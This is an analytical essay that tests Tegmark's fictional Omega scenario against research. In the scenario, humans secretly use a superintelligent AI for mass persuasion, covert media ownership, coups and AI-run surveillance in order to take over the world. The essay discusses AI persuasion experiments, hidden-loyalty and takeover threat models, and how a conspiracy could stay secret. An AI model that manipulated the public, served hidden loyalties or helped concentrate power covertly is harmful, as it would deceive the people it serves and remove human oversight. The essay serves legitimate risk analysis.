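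Successful new channels have also needed more time than the Omegas allow. Fox News started in October 1996 and did not overtake CNN in the ratings until early 2002. Buying established channels is quicker. The political scientists Gregory Martin and Joshua McCrain found that the American local television stations the Sinclair group bought in 2017 soon covered more national politics, slanted further to the right, and lost only a few viewers.

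### Persuasion sequences and the seven slogans

Even before the second phase, attentive viewers notice that the channels are nudging people towards the political centre. Channels aimed at mutually hostile groups still criticise the other side, but they concentrate on money and power and drop the personal attacks and rumours. From the second year the Omegas push harder. To calm a conflict between two countries, they release documentaries in both that give a more nuanced history of the conflict, run news stories about who profits from it, and put likeable characters from the other country into popular shows. Their films about nuclear war help build support for smaller arsenals.

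The Omegas also sell online courses on almost every subject and give many away. Prometheus adapts each course to the learner's language, culture and existing knowledge. It uses the same teaching skill to make what Tegmark calls "persuasion sequences", series of videos in which each video shifts the viewer's opinion a little and makes them want to watch another on a related topic, which will probably shift it further.

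The second part of that design matters as much as the first. In a sequence of ten videos, if 80% of viewers go on from each video to the next, the average person who starts the sequence watches about 4.5 of them. If 95% go on, the average is about 8. The Omegas could therefore almost double the effect of a sequence without making any single video more convincing.

Commentators eventually notice growing support for a programme with seven slogans, which call for:

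1. democracy
2. lower taxes
3. fewer social services from the state
4. smaller military budgets
5. free trade
6. open borders
7. companies that act responsibly towards society

The hidden aim is to wear down every existing centre of power. Items 2 to 6 weaken states, which lose income, tasks, armed forces and control over what crosses their borders. Democracy gives the Omegas' businesses more influence over who leads a country, because a television channel can reach voters more easily than it can reach a dictator. Socially responsible companies then run the schools, clinics and care homes that governments used to run, or should have run. Older firms cannot compete with Prometheus in a free market, and political parties and religious groups have no comparable means of persuasion.

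The programme also divides its opponents. Right-wing parties already support tax cuts and better conditions for business, although the Omegas' firms get most of the benefit. Left-wing parties dislike the cuts to public services but welcome the smaller armies and the fall in poverty.

It would be hard to persuade voters to support some of the slogans. In 2025 only about a quarter of Americans told the polling company Gallup that they wanted more immigration, and open borders would go much further. The first slogan, democracy, would be hard to achieve for a different reason. V-Dem, a Swedish research institute that rates political systems, estimated that 72% of the world's people lived under autocratic governments in 2024, and a campaign that wins votes is of little use in those countries until they hold free elections.

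### Experiments on AI persuasion

When Tegmark published the story, nobody had good evidence on whether an AI could change political opinions, but there is now a great deal. In the largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked by text with one of 19 AI models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

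Telling a model simply to be as persuasive as it could moved opinion by 8.3 points, and telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Further training helped too. In one method, the system sent whichever of at least 12 possible replies a second model predicted would change the person's mind most. This added 2.3 points for freely available models, but much less for the leading commercial ones. Adapting the argument to the individual added only 0.4 points. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Customising the Omegas' courses might keep people watching, but would probably do little to convince them.

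Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining every method would have a maximum effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in training compute. If that trend continued, a model trained with a thousand times as much compute would be about 5 points more persuasive. Prometheus might find methods that the trend does not capture, but these results don't suggest that more intelligence brings unlimited influence.

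In the most persuasive conditions, about 30% of the models' factual claims were wrong, compared with 16% on average. David Rand, one of the researchers, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that it is "not like lies are more compelling than truth". Models that made more claims simply made more mistakes as well. This is a problem for a news organisation that depends on its reputation, unless Prometheus can produce as many claims and get them right.

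*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes a paper in which Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether AI could change people's views of candidates. Before the 2024 presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the favoured candidate rose by around 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. According to the health website The Doctor Will See You Now, the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points and the pro-Trump model moved Harris voters by 1.51. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, with samples that the website gives as 1,530 and 2,118, opposing voters moved further, by about 10 points. In Massachusetts, conversations about a ballot measure on psychedelic drugs also shifted opinions by more than 10 points. People knew much less about that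 measure than about Trump, which probably made their opinions easier to change.

AI can also persuade people better than skilled humans can. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants. One group of human persuaders was made up of 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still moved opinion by 4.6 points more than they did. After 43 of the debaters had practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, it still led by 4.1 points.

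That lead disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to short messages at human speed. Without the limit, it wrote replies of almost 300 words in under a second and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 with it. So its advantage seems to come mostly from how much information it can deliver. Although a television programme cannot respond to each viewer, Prometheus could fill every minute of one with relevant facts.

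In the last experiment, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that AI also increased petition signing by 19.7 percentage points. But they found no correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour, so a 10-point change in agreement is a poor guide to how many people would vote differently.

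Moreover, the Omegas rely mainly on video, while most of these results come from two-way conversation. In the accepted version of the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues report that a 200-word message written by an AI moved opinion by 6.1 or 6.9 points, depending on the model, and that a conversation with the same model moved it by about 3 points more. The message therefore had about two-thirds of the conversation's effect. A team starting in 2026 could gain the remaining third by adding a chatbot tutor to every course.

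### Fading effects and scarce attention

These effects fade. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of the change in opinion remained after a month. In September 2026 the team that had tested the debaters surveyed 2,782 of its participants again, most of them about ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Among those who had talked about Save the Children, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

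A channel owner can repeat a message. If 40% of the effect survives each month and each monthly repeat adds the same effect as the first, the total approaches 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + ... = 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7 times the first effect. Daily repeats could do more, though each would probably have less effect once people had heard the same case many times. Repetition would mainly keep opinions from drifting back before election day.

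Real campaigns persuade far fewer people than experiments do. In a 2018 paper, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American general elections. Their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on people's choice of candidate was zero. Vargiu and Nai, who cite this work, put the realistic effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point. In a general election most voters already know which party they prefer, and the other side is campaigning too. Kalla and Broockman did find effects in primaries and on ballot measures, where party labels don't decide how people vote. This favours the Omegas' approach of spending years on issues such as trade and disarmament before asking anyone to vote for a candidate.

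Participants in experiments are also paid for their attention. Lin's even knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia. Outside a survey, few people choose to argue with a machine about housing policy for a quarter of an hour. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that AI persuasion, including the cost of reaching people, costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. About 155 million Americans voted in 2024. Persuading 5% of them at $74 each would cost about $570 million, less than six days of the film company's revenue. Traditional campaigning would cost about eight days' revenue. The cost per voter would rise once the team had reached the most accessible people, so it would run out of people willing to listen long before it ran out of money.

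The Omegas' best answer is their entertainment business, because people who would never watch a documentary about an enemy country may watch a drama with a charming character from there. Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea found evidence of this kind of influence in Brazil, where the Globo network's soap operas mostly showed small families. As Globo's signal spread between the 1970s and 1991, women in the areas it reached had fewer children than similar women elsewhere.

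### What channel owners have achieved

Studies of real television channels come closer to the Omegas' plan, because they measure votes after years of ordinary viewing. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan studied Fox News, which cable companies introduced in some American towns earlier than in others. By the 2000 presidential election, about a fifth of the 9,256 towns in their data had it. Between 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in those towns than in similar towns without the channel. From this they calculated that 3% to 28% of viewers who would not otherwise have voted Republican did so because of Fox, depending on how they defined a viewer.

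Gregory Martin and Ali Yurukoglu instead used channel numbers to measure the effect of Fox News. People watch a channel slightly more if it has a low number, and the numbers vary from place to place for reasons unrelated to politics. They estimated that without Fox News the Republican vote share would have been 0.46 points lower in 2000 and 6.3 points lower in 2008, when the channel had more viewers and a more conservative slant. The 2008 figure relies heavily on their model of how viewers choose channels and change their views. The same model implied that cable news could influence elections much more if fewer owners controlled it, as happens when the Omegas buy up their rivals.

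The closest real parallel is Italy, where Silvio Berlusconi built a network of commercial television channels in the early 1980s. The channels showed films, quizzes and soap operas, and had no national news programmes until 1991. Berlusconi founded a political party, Forza Italia, shortly before the 1994 election and became prime minister. Ruben Durante, Paolo Pinotti and Andrea Tesei compared towns that could receive his channels before 1985 with similar towns that got them later. Forza Italia's share of the vote in 1994 was about one percentage point higher in the towns with early reception, and the advantage lasted for five elections. This difference understates the channels' total influence, since almost everyone could watch them by 1994.

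The effect was strongest among people who had been children when the channels arrived and among older viewers. Durante and his colleagues found that the children grew up with weaker reading and number skills and less interest in civic life. The older viewers got used to the channels and then watched their news programmes, which favoured Berlusconi. The Omegas could reproduce that loyalty, but they also give their audience excellent free education, which on this evidence might make people harder to persuade with a simple political message.

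Television can matter more where voters have few other sources. In Russia's 1999 parliamentary election, NTV was the only national channel independent of the government. Ruben Enikolopov, Maria Petrova and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya estimated that access to NTV cut the government party's vote by 8.9 percentage points. But controlling a dominant channel does not guarantee victory. Poland's public television strongly supported the governing Law and Justice party before the 2023 election, and the party still lost its majority.

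Audiences also limit how far an owner can shift a channel's politics. After Fox News called Arizona for Joe Biden on election night in 2020, many viewers switched to Newsmax, a smaller channel that was more willing to say Trump had won. If the Omegas' channel for one faction suddenly praised the other, some viewers would look for a replacement, so the team would have to change its coverage slowly or own the replacement too.

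### How many votes a channel could move

The persuasion rates for Fox News can be used to roughly estimate the channels' effect on an election. If 40% of a country's voters watch the Omegas' channels and half of those viewers already support the party the Omegas prefer, that leaves 20% of the electorate to persuade. The party would gain 0.6 percentage points at a persuasion rate of 3% and 5.6 points at 28%. In a two-way contest, the lead would change by twice as much, because each voter who switches also takes a vote from the other side.

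The table applies both figures to some recent votes, assuming that the Omegas backed the loser.

| Vote | Winner's lead (points) | Switch needed (points) | Result with a 0.6-point switch | Result with a 5.6-point switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US presidential election in Florida, 2000 | 0.01 | Under 0.01 | Reversed | Reversed |
| South Korean presidential election, 2022 | 0.7 | 0.4 | Reversed | Reversed |
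| Polish presidential run-off, 2025 | 1.8 | 0.9 | Unchanged | Reversed |
| British referendum on leaving the EU, 2016 | 3.8 | 1.9 | Unchanged | Reversed |
| French presidential run-off, 2022 | 17.1 | 8.6 | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Even an effect as small as the low estimate would have decided the American presidential election in 2000, when George W. Bush won Florida by 537 votes. An owner of popular channels in many countries could therefore expect to swing some close elections.

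Tegmark's Omegas, however, win by landslides. To turn an even contest into a 60–40 victory, they would have to gain 10 points, or half of all the persuadable viewers in this example. If their channels reached 80% of voters instead of 40%, the high rate of 28% would gain them 11.2 points. They would thus need both a near-monopoly of the news and a persuasion rate at the top of the range researchers have measured. Tegmark gives them something close to that monopoly, and a machine better than any human editor could help them persuade viewers.

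It would also take years. Most national parliaments sit for four or five years, so if the persuasion phase began in year two, some countries would not vote until year six or seven. In the United States, only a third of the Senate is up for election every two years.

### Grooming the candidates

Prometheus selects the people who would make the best candidates, and the Omegas groom them and use all their influence to get them elected. The candidates present themselves as centrists. They call the right greedy for wanting bailouts and accuse the left of taxing, spending and stifling innovation. Almost nobody knows who chose them, and Tegmark does not say whether the candidates do.

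Berlusconi did something similar openly. Managers from his advertising company helped select and train Forza Italia's candidates in 1994, and the party came first within a few months of being founded. But his government lasted only until December, when a coalition partner withdrew its support.

Ukraine had a clearer landslide. From 2015 a channel owned by the businessman Ihor Kolomoisky showed *Servant of the People*, a comedy in which Volodymyr Zelensky played a teacher who unexpectedly becomes president. In 2019 Zelensky won the real presidency with 73% of the second-round vote. His party, named after the series, then won a majority in parliament with candidates who were all new to it. Entertainment can evidently turn someone into a candidate, but a channel owner cannot count on the winner's gratitude. In 2023 the Ukrainian authorities arrested Kolomoisky on suspicion of fraud.

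The Omegas also improve people's lives through jobs and community projects, and polls in the story show that most voters think things are going well. Voters tend to reward governments for good times, so this would normally help whoever is in office. The Omegas might therefore find it easiest to win over existing leaders, and they do give local politicians generous donations and a share of the credit.

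### Rules on media ownership

Many countries restrict foreign ownership of the media. India limits foreign investors to 26% of a digital news company, and Russia limits them to 20% of any media company. In such countries, the Omegas would need local people to pose as owners. In the United States, foreigners need permission to own more than 25% of a broadcaster's parent company, and no company's stations may reach more than 39% of households. Neither limit covers channels that exist only on cable or the internet, which could include most of the Omegas' channels. American campaign-finance law also exempts news and commentary from spending rules, unless a party or candidate controls the outlet.

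European rules would cause more trouble. Since August 2025, the European Media Freedom Act has required news companies, including online ones, to publish the names of their ultimate owners. Two opposed channels with the same hidden owner would break this rule from the day they opened. The Act also requires national authorities to examine whether large media mergers would reduce the range of opinions.

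Regulators sometimes check whether a channel's official owner controls it. In February 2021 Ofcom, the British broadcasting regulator, withdrew the Chinese news channel CGTN's licence because the company holding the licence did not control what the channel showed. But Ofcom acted only after a complaint, and CGTN's links to the Chinese state were publicly known. Ofcom also requires licensed channels to report news with due impartiality. This rule would restrict the Omegas' persuasion phase on British television but not on a website.

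Friendly politicians can remove such obstacles. In October 1984 Italian judges shut down Berlusconi's broadcasts in several regions because the law did not allow private national networks. Within days the prime minister, his friend Bettino Craxi, issued a decree to put them back on the air. In 2018 the owners of more than 400 pro-government media outlets in Hungary gave them to a single foundation. The government declared the merger to be of national strategic importance, so the competition authority could not examine it.

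## A private alliance that becomes a world government

Even with friendly parties in office, every country still has its own treasury, courts and army, so the Omegas do not yet control the world. In the last step of the plan, the team makes governments less important by doing most of their work for them.

The Omegas' companies begin by spending much of their profits on community projects, often hiring people who lost their jobs when these companies drove older firms out of business. In the Nautilus version, Prometheus works out which jobs would do the most good in each place at the lowest cost. Where the state already provides a lot, people work in care, culture and community life. In poorer regions, the companies also run schools, clinics, housing and basic infrastructure. Support for a universal basic income, a tax-funded payment to everyone, collapses because the companies already provide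 something similar.

A group of companies then founds the Humanitarian Alliance, officially to coordinate these projects. Prometheus secretly writes the Alliance's plans and ranks them by benefit per dollar. Instead of handing out cash, the Alliance gives people jobs that serve its cause, and many become more loyal to it than to their own governments. Tax cuts shrink national budgets until the Alliance spends far more than all governments combined. The few rulers who refuse the Omegas' money fall in "carefully orchestrated coups or mass uprisings".

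### Outspending every government

The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts world output in 2025 at $118.2 trillion. Governments spend about 40% of output in advanced economies and about 30% in emerging ones. If the world average is 36%, governments worldwide spend about $42.5 trillion a year.

After three months, the Omegas' film company takes in $36.5 billion a year. The Omegas' revenue would have to grow about 1,170-fold to match the spending of the world's governments, which means doubling every year for a little over ten years. The true multiple may be higher, because data for emerging economies often cover only central government, according to the IMF's *Fiscal Monitor* (2026). Government spending is also rising. The IMF expects world output to reach $126.3 trillion in 2026, so if governments keep spending 36% of it, their budgets will grow in one year by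 about 80 times the film company's annual revenue.

Revenue also has to cover wages and materials, so the Alliance could spend only what was left. In Fortune magazine's 2025 ranking, the world's 500 largest companies took in about $42 trillion, almost exactly as much as governments spent, but their profit was only about $3 trillion. To match government spending, the Alliance would need about 14 times that profit.

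The most plausible source of so much money is the pay of the workers the robots replace. Workers receive a little over half of world income. If the Omegas' machines did half of all work, and the companies kept what those workers had earned, the companies would have about $31 trillion a year before the cost of the machines. The Alliance would then pay part of this money back to the same workers for doing community projects.

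Tegmark writes that the Alliance's budget grew to "dwarf" those of all governments combined. If this means five times as much, and the Alliance spends half of world output, governments would spend 10%. That is roughly the share that governments of industrial countries spent in the late nineteenth century.

Real governments are moving in the opposite direction. According to the IMF's *Fiscal Policy under Pressure* (2026), public debt rose to just under 94% of world output in 2025 and is projected to reach 100% by 2029, a year earlier than the IMF had projected in April 2025. The IMF attributes the strain on public finances to spending on social needs and defence, the wish to depend less on other countries, and rising interest costs. Emerging economies ran an average deficit of 6.1% of output in 2025. Ukraine, which is at war, ran a deficit of 23.3%, and a television series would not persuade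 it to cut its army while the fighting continued.

Debt could still help the Omegas once their parties were in office. At an average rate of 3%, governments owe about $3.3 trillion a year in interest, and they cannot stop paying it without defaulting. They would therefore have to fund tax cuts by cutting services and defence, which the Omegas want to shrink.

### The price of gratitude

Tegmark explains the voters' contentment by saying that the poorest half of humanity had earned only about 4% of world income, so the Omegas' companies could win them over with a modest share of their profits.

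The World Inequality Report, from a research group that includes the economist Thomas Piketty, gives about twice that share: around 9% in the 2018 edition and 8.5% in the 2022 edition. But these figures adjust for lower prices in poor countries. In 2021, world output was $157 trillion with that adjustment and $98 trillion at market exchange rates. The poorest half's 8.5% was worth about $13.4 trillion in adjusted dollars. If prices where they live are 30% of the American level, this is $4 trillion at market rates, or 4% of the total. The unadjusted share is more useful for a company that earns its money in rich countries and spends it in poor ones. Tegmark does not say how he measured income, but his figure is defensible as an unadjusted share.

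India's rural employment scheme gives an idea of the cost. In the financial year 2023–24, it gave about 60 million households an average of 52 days of paid work, for about $12.7 billion. The table compares this cost, and the costs of some larger aims, with the film company's revenue. The figure of $5,000 per job is an assumption, and would be far too low in a rich country.

| What the money pays for in a year | Cost | Multiple of the film company's revenue |
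|---|---|---|
| 52 days of work for 170 million rural Indian households | $36 billion | 1 |
| A 10% rise in income for the world's poorest half | $470 billion | 13 |
| Jobs at $5,000 a year for a billion displaced workers | $5 trillion | About 140 |
| Everything that governments spent in 2025 | $42.5 trillion | About 1,170 |

The Omegas could thus win goodwill across much of the poor world long before they could replace a state. Supporting displaced workers would cost much more. The companies would have to pay them around when the robots arrived, since unemployed people are unlikely to wait years for a community project.

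People might also be grateful to local politicians rather than the Alliance, since the Omegas let those politicians share the credit for the projects. In a 2012 study of African opinion surveys, Audrey Sacks found no sign that services from foreign donors and charities weakened people's acceptance of their own government's authority. If anything, the two were positively correlated. The correlation doesn't establish cause, and the charities were far smaller than the Alliance, but the result counts against Tegmark's assumption that people become loyal to whoever pays for the services.

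Some ordinary people would have reason to object. Most of the Omegas' companies stay off the stock market, saying that shareholders would block their community spending. As these companies take over, listed firms lose value, and so do the pension funds that own them. Someone, presumably Prometheus, also keeps beating the investment firms' trading programs, although the team had earlier rejected share trading as a business. Retired people in rich countries vote in large numbers, and free elder care might not make up for a smaller pension.

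### Armies, police and courts

The sociologist Max Weber defined a state as the body that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of force in its territory. By that definition, running every school in the world would not make the Alliance a government. Tegmark says little about how the Alliance acquires force, and police and courts play no part in the story. He says the media have reduced conflict so much that military spending is largely unnecessary, and that growing prosperity has removed most reasons for war.

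The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that the world's armed forces cost about $2.7 trillion in 2024, 9.4% more than in 2023 after inflation. Nine countries had a total of about 12,200 nuclear warheads in January 2025. In the story, the Omegas' films help shrink these arsenals, but Tegmark never says who holds the remaining weapons when the Alliance takes over. Whatever its budget, a government with even a few warheads could refuse the Alliance's orders.

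States have also stopped rich companies without an army. In 2003 Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the main owner of the oil company Yukos, was the richest man in Russia. He funded opposition parties and a charitable foundation, as the Omegas do on a larger scale. In October, police arrested him at gunpoint on his aircraft. The authorities then sent Yukos huge tax bills and broke it up. An unfriendly government could do the same to the Alliance's local companies, and the Omegas would lose the factories and staff there, though not Prometheus.

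The plan also depends on coups against the rulers who hold out. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227, just under half, succeeded. If ten rulers held out and each coup had an even chance, the probability that all ten would succeed at the first attempt would be about 1 in 1,000. If Prometheus raised each coup's chance to 90%, the probability would be 35%. The Omegas could try again after a failure, but a surviving ruler could question prisoners and trace bank transfers. There may also be more than ten holdouts. The V-Dem Institute, which rates political systems, counted 91 autocracies in 2024, so Tegmark's "few dictators" implies that most autocratic rulers sold out or allowed free elections.

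### Three ways AI makes coups easier

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, examine how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. Coups have always needed many helpers, and helpers can refuse. In August 1991 a coup by Soviet hardliners collapsed within three days, partly because commanders would not storm the Russian parliament. AI could remove this protection, and the three researchers identify three risk factors:

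- **AI loyal to one leader.** A head of state or a general replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that person, so nobody is left to refuse.
- **Hidden loyalties.** The head of an AI project builds systems that appear to serve their users but secretly serve the builder. Military robots might pass every security test and then carry out a coup.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people have sole use of AI that is far better than humans at strategy, persuasion, weapons design or hacking. They use it to gain power until they can take over.

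The Omegas rely mainly on exclusive access to Prometheus, which provides better strategic advice and more persuasive videos than anyone else can get. They do not need its skills in weapons or hacking, and AI never replaces the soldiers in the story. Tegmark gives no sign that the robots on sale contain hidden instructions, and the team would be afraid to let Prometheus write any. However, some companies and news channels that claim to be independent are secretly loyal to the Omegas.

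Their other main tool is consent, which they win by providing services. Soldiers in a coup have to decide on a particular night whether to obey an illegal order, but a civil servant whose department loses a tenth of its budget each year while a nearby private clinic improves never faces such a decision. The Omegas' route is therefore much slower than a coup but also harder to resist, because most of the steps are individually legal and popular.

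Davidson and his colleagues recommend that AI developers check their systems for hidden loyalties, enforce rules against misuse and share their most capable systems with several independent parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical purposes from more than one supplier. Sharing would hinder the Omegas most. With a similar machine, a government could trace the Alliance's money, and competitors could make equally good products. Checking Prometheus for hidden loyalties would achieve less, since the Omegas can gain control of the world with a machine that does exactly what they ask.

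### The East India Company

A private company has governed a large population before. The English East India Company began in 1600 as a group of merchants with a royal charter. In 1765, after its army had defeated the rulers of northern India, the Mughal emperor gave the company the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces, where perhaps 20 million people lived. By the early nineteenth century it had about 260,000 soldiers, roughly twice as many as the British army. In the mid-eighteenth century its head office had only about 35 permanent staff, so a small headquarters can direct a very large organisation.

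The company's income did not make it independent. It kept collecting taxes during the Bengal famine of 1769 and 1770, but by 1772 it was short of money and asked the British government for help. Parliament lent it £1.4 million and in 1773 passed a law that brought it under partial supervision. A government board took control of its political decisions in 1784, and Parliament ended its monopoly of trade with India in 1813. After the uprising of 1857, which began among the company's own soldiers, the Crown took over its territories and army.

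Britain began to supervise the company only eight years after the company started collecting taxes, but took another 85 years to replace it. Parliament could act because it had granted the charter, and because the company needed the state's money and naval protection. The Omegas try to avoid such dependence. They need no charter or loans, and they weaken states everywhere before anyone knows there is a single company to supervise.

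The Alliance would be weaker than the East India Company in other respects. The Company took its revenue by force, so it could survive being unpopular. The Alliance collects no taxes and has no army, so it depends on the Omegas' profits and on the goodwill of the people it serves. If a rival developed an equally good AI and the profits fell, the Alliance would have to cut its services or find another way to rule.

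### The chief executive as tyrant

In chapter 4 of *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) himself asks readers to suppose that the Omegas' chief executive has goals like those of Hitler or Stalin and hides them until he has enough power. Alternatively, he starts with good intentions and power corrupts him. Nothing in the prelude rules out either version, since even the other Omegas know only what he tells them.

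He first uses Prometheus for surveillance. It reads every email and text message, listens to every phone call, watches the cameras and tracks people's payments and movements. Tegmark writes that Prometheus would understand all electronic communications, whereas the American surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 aimed to record them for possible later analysis.

Next, everyone has to wear a "security bracelet", officially because of crime, terrorism and medical emergencies. The bracelet uploads the wearer's location, health and conversations, punishes minor offences with electric shocks or injections, and kills anyone who tries to remove it. The system would carry out an order to murder a whole group of people, which human police officers might refuse. Tegmark concludes that such a state would be "virtually impossible" to overthrow. A less patient chief executive could skip the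 elections by releasing a deadly germ and offering the antidote only through the bracelet.

The germ and the bracelet are fictional, but AI has made the surveillance much more realistic since 2017. Suppose 8.2 billion people each speak 16,000 words a day, a figure from recordings of American students. At the ten cents per million tokens (words or parts of words) that some small language models cost in 2025, having AI read all of it would cost about $6 billion a year. Turning the speech into text first, at four cents an hour, would cost about $210 billion a year, or about 0.5% of what governments spend. A tyrant would still have to get a microphone near everyone and deal with mistakes. If the system wrongly flagged one person in a thousand each day, it would raise about 8 million false alarms daily.

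In this variant the takeover no longer depends only on exclusive access. It also relies on automatic police, which are AI loyal to one leader, the danger that Davidson and his colleagues put first. The leader no longer needs popular support, and Tegmark uses game theory to explain why this matters. A hierarchy is stable if it is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody would gain by changing strategy alone. Hierarchies can achieve this mainly through benefits or mainly through fear. People would have reason to turn against the Alliance if it stopped helping them, but the bracelet makes obedience the safer choice however badly the ruler behaves.

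### Peace without informed consent

Tegmark leaves the judgement to his readers and admits that he does not know the team's goal. SuperSummary's *Life 3.0*, a study guide, says the takeover brings large material benefits to most people, above all the poorest, but also turns companies into unelected rulers, which the guide finds ironic in a campaign for democracy. Mind Matters' *How AI could run the world* (2018) rates the benefits lower and calls the result "a bureaucrat's idea of a vastly better place".

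The case for the Omegas is stronger than these summaries suggest. Their world has no major wars, and far fewer people are poor. Billions of people had not chosen their rulers before Prometheus either, because they lived under autocratic governments. Even in democracies, voters seldom know who pays for the campaigns. Tegmark thinks a single world government could probably be stable with present technology if everyone shared a language, culture, values and level of prosperity, although people today might be unwilling or unable to move to one. The Omegas' projects and media channels bring the world somewhat closer to those conditions.

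However, the landslide elections do not show that people agreed to be ruled by the Omegas. Voters chose parties that promised lower taxes and free trade, and the Omegas spent heavily to keep them from finding out that they were also choosing whether a secret team with a superintelligent machine should run the planet. Consent obtained through this deception does little to justify the Omegas' rule. Most of the people who carried out the plan, including the journalists, engineers and community workers, also did not know what they were helping to build.

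Voters cannot take back their decision. They can still remove a national government, but it no longer controls much. The Alliance holds no elections, its companies have few outside shareholders, and no court has authority over it as a whole. Leaving becomes harder the longer the Alliance governs well. A country that wanted to leave would have to rebuild its hospitals, schools and tax offices while its citizens went without the services they had come to rely on.

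The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that a person with a kind master is still unfree, because the master can interfere at will. People who care mainly about welfare may accept this loss of freedom if it ends poverty, but they also have to consider what happens later. The Omegas will die or hand over power, and a government or a rival could seize Prometheus at any time. If the chance of control passing to a tyrant were only 1% a year, it would be 63% over a century, and under the Alliance nobody outside the team could lower it.

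## Whether the project could stay secret

The Omegas' rule depends on deception, so they have to stay secretive from the first Friday until the end of the story. They hide four main things, each from different people.

| Secret | Who must not find out | What could give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Prometheus exists | Colleagues, families, other laboratories | An Omega who talks, or results that so few people could not have produced |
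| The Omegas own the businesses | Tax inspectors, banks, company registers, journalists | Payments between firms that claim to have no connection |
| Prometheus uses a lot of computing | Chip sellers, cloud companies, power suppliers | Large orders, electricity use, new buildings |
| The Omegas plan to take over | Intelligence services, politicians, voters | Bribes, coups, and the same slogans in many countries |

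Many countries check company ownership so weakly that good lawyers might protect the second secret for years. Keeping the other three depends mostly on how many people know about Prometheus and how much equipment it needs.

### A small core and many unwitting employees

The Omegas limit the number of people who could betray them. Only they know what Prometheus is, and they give the people they hire false explanations.

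The team's colleagues may be harder to deceive, because they understand AI. They like having the Omegas around for the prestige and for the improved algorithms the team sometimes shares. After the first weekend, the Omegas have to keep acting like dreamers while secretly running a media company.

Tegmark does not say how many Omegas there are. Fifty would be plausible for a research team, but as the plan advances, more people gain knowledge that could endanger the secret. The lawyers who conceal the ownership of the firms know that the owner wants to stay hidden. The people who deliver bribes or organise coups know more, though they may not know about the AI.

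Keeping employees ignorant also has a drawback, because someone who doesn't know there is a secret has no reason to protect it. A marketing assistant in Yakutsk can tell friends that she has never met an animator, and an engineer can look up the supposed author of a brilliant research report. Each of these acts is harmless alone, but a patient journalist could put several such clues together.

### A model of leaks

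In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), the physicist David Robert Grimes proposed a way to calculate how long a group can keep a secret. He wanted to test popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the Moon landings. He assumed that each of N insiders has the same small probability p of exposing the secret in any year, whether on purpose or by accident.

The probability that nobody exposes it in a year is (1 − p)^N, so the probability that at least one person does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes used this as a constant rate of exposure. The probability L that the secret is out after t years is then:

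L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

To estimate p, he used three real scandals and assumed that each had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did. The American National Security Agency (NSA) had about 30,000 staff and kept its PRISM internet surveillance programme secret for about six years, which gives a p of 4.09 in a million. The Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left black men with syphilis untreated, gives almost the same figure. A scandal over unreliable forensic evidence at the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) involved only about 500 people and lasted six years, which gives 245 in a million, about 60 times the NSA figure.

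The table shows the probability of exposure for both the lowest and the highest of these estimates.

| Insiders | 5 years, low p | 5 years, high p | 20 years, low p | 20 years, high p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1% | 6% | 0.4% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 66% | 8% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 18% | 99% | 55% | Almost 100% |

A team of fifty therefore looks fairly likely to keep the secret for five years at either rate. If all the employees had to know about Prometheus, the plan would depend heavily on which rate was right. Tegmark's decision to keep almost everyone unaware of it fits the model well, since Grimes thought secrets last more because few people know them than because those people are unusually discreet.

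The figures are much less certain than the formula suggests. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes used only secrets that came out. Nobody can count the secrets that never did, so the true value of p might be lower. Hagen also objects that Grimes counted whole institutions as insiders, which would make his estimate of p too low. If only 300 people at the NSA had known about PRISM, p would be about 100 times higher, and fifty Omegas would have a 10% chance of exposure in five years. Grimes acknowledged this problem and deliberately chose large numbers to give conspirators the benefit of the doubt.

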